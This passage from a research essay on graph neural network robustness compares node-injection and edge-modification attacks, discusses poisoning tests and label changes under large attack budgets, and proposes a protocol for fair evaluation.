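Preserving statistics such as the degree distribution doesn't guarantee that an attack is unnoticeable. Chen and colleagues point out that shuffling the features among the nodes changes the meaning of the graph completely but leaves every degree the same. *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* gives a similar example, in which repeatedly picking two random edges and exchanging their endpoints can rewire the entire graph without changing the degree distribution. Zheng and colleagues conclude that unnoticeability should depend on what a defender can observe, not on a rule the attacker chooses.

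These are good objections to a particular definition, but they aren't strong reasons to leave out poisoning tests. A model retrained on current data will learn from any fake accounts or altered links in it, whether or not anyone can define how noticeable they are. A poisoning test can use the same limits on nodes, edges and features as an evasion test, without any claim that the result looks natural.

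Chen and colleagues take their experiment with random labels as a sign that research on heavily poisoned graphs is impractical. But if an operator can't detect bad data from training accuracy, that is also a reason to measure how much damage such data would do.

Poisoning could also change the ranking of the two attacks. Theorem 1 assumes fixed parameters, so it does not cover a model trained on the attacked graph. An injector might be able to attach false labels to new nodes, as NIPA does, while a modifier could disturb the neighbourhoods of the few labelled nodes used for training. An evaluator should report evasion and poisoning separately, because a result in one setting does not imply the same result in the other.

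Zheng and colleagues say their two scenarios are not the only valid ones. They also warn against adding many detailed limits in advance, since new attacks and defences may make those limits obsolete.

### When the attack changes the correct label

A large budget can make it unclear whether a changed prediction is an error. *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* studied this with synthetic graphs of 1,000 nodes in two classes. Two nodes had a 0.63% chance of being linked if they were of the same class and a 0.15% chance if they were of different classes, which gives roughly the mix of edges in Cora.

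The table shows the percentage of nodes whose most likely class changed when an attacker linked them to nodes of the other class. "Most likely" here means most likely given the process that generated the graph. Each column covers a set of graphs with more or less informative features, and its label gives the best accuracy possible from features alone.

| Edges added to each node | 68.4% | 83.4% | 92.6% | 99.3% |
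|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 4.4% | 1.9% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 25.7% | 14.1% | 6.2% | 0.7% |
| 3 | 46.8% | 28.8% | 14.3% | 1.7% |
| As many as the node already has | 55.4% | 39.6% | 21.9% | 3.2% |
| Two more than the node already has | 99.4% | 80.5% | 51.7% | 9.1% |

The less the features reveal, the fewer edges it takes to change the correct answer. The targeted attacks on Arxiv and Aminer can add more neighbours than the average node has, so this problem could be serious for them.

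The paper calls a model over-robust if it keeps its original prediction after the most likely class has changed. On one set of graphs, over-robustness made up 30.3% of a GCN's measured robustness when the attacker connected nodes with similar features, and 11.4% under Nettack, a stronger attack. Adding label propagation, which passes known labels along the edges, lowered the 30.3% to 20.9%.

The process that generates a real graph is unknown, so the evidence from real graphs is indirect. On Cora-ML, the median GCN prediction for papers with one neighbour stayed the same after more than ten edge changes. This looks like over-robustness, but the test used a deliberately weak attack, and a stronger one would probably have needed fewer changes.

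How much this matters depends on what the label means. If a paper's text determines its topic, a thousand fake citations won't change that topic, and it is correct for a model to ignore them. The calculation on synthetic graphs, however, describes an observer who trusts every edge. If links help determine the label, as with community membership, enough new links might change the true label.

The experiment added edges only between existing nodes. A fake node has no true label, so to extend the experiment to injection, an evaluator would have to decide what the node's features indicate about its class. Extreme features would be strong evidence for the wrong class if the observer took them at face value, and an obvious sign of an attack otherwise.

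The paper found that under strong attacks, ranking models by ordinary robustness gave the same order as a ranking that accounted for changed labels, but under weak attacks the two rankings could differ substantially. It did not test whether the same holds when comparing injection with modification.

### An evaluation protocol

A fair comparison doesn't need a perfect unit of account, but it does need enough information for readers to apply their own. The following protocol would provide it:

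1. Give both attackers the same access. Start with evasion and inductive training, and state how much of the graph, which labels and how many queries each attacker gets. Repeat the test with full knowledge of the model, since a defence should not depend on secrecy, and then with a model trained on the attacked graph.
2. Run several strong attacks of each kind on the same models and keep the most harmful result for each model. The modifier needs a gradient-based search that works on large graphs, and the injector should choose its own targets instead of copying the modifier's edges.
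3. Let both attackers adapt to each defence. If the injector may disguise new nodes to pass a similarity filter, the modifier should be able to search for edges that the filter accepts.
4. Report every attack in several units: nodes added, edges added, edges deleted, feature entries changed, and new neighbours as a share of each target's original degree. If the system is real, add an estimate of the cost.
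5. Test a range of budgets, from a single edge per target up to the largest budget in the literature, and plot accuracy against each unit.
6. Repeat the injection attacks with exact copies of real nodes, with small changes to those copies and with the full feature range. Where features come from text, include text that someone could actually submit. Give the modifier matching feature limits.
7. Include a network that ignores edges, and report targets whose neighbourhoods have at least doubled separately from the rest.

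The attacker should optimise separately for each limit. An attacker who can inject only a limited number of nodes will give each node as many edges as possible, while one with a limit on edges will prefer many nodes with few edges each. Converting the results of one experiment to another unit would therefore understate what an attacker could do under a limit set in that unit.

Curves across a range of budgets also guard against choosing a single budget that favours one attack. Chen and colleagues vary the node and edge budgets for injection attacks, with and without their disguise. But when describing their plots of similarity between neighbours, they mention that earlier plots used budgets "resulting in the maximum harm when compared with GMA". A single budget chosen this way can show that an advantage exists, but not how often it occurs.

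The results should include the variation between runs. Chen and colleagues average over five or ten runs and leave out the variance for lack of space, so readers can't tell whether a difference of one or two points is meaningful.

Once a GNN under attack performs worse than the network without edges, the attack has removed the benefit of using the graph. Its operator would then do better to ignore the edges, so further losses matter less in practice. A modifier can still mislead this baseline by changing a target's own features, so the baseline should be tested against those attacks too. Ignoring edges makes it robust to changes in them, but it would also keep its prediction when new edges gave good reason to change it.

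An evaluator could also report an exchange rate between the two attacks instead of declaring one of them stronger. Suppose that 60 injected nodes and 300 edited edges each lower accuracy by ten points on the same model. At that level of harm, one injected node is worth five edits. Injection is then the cheaper attack if a fake account costs the attacker less money than five edits, and modification is cheaper if it costs more.
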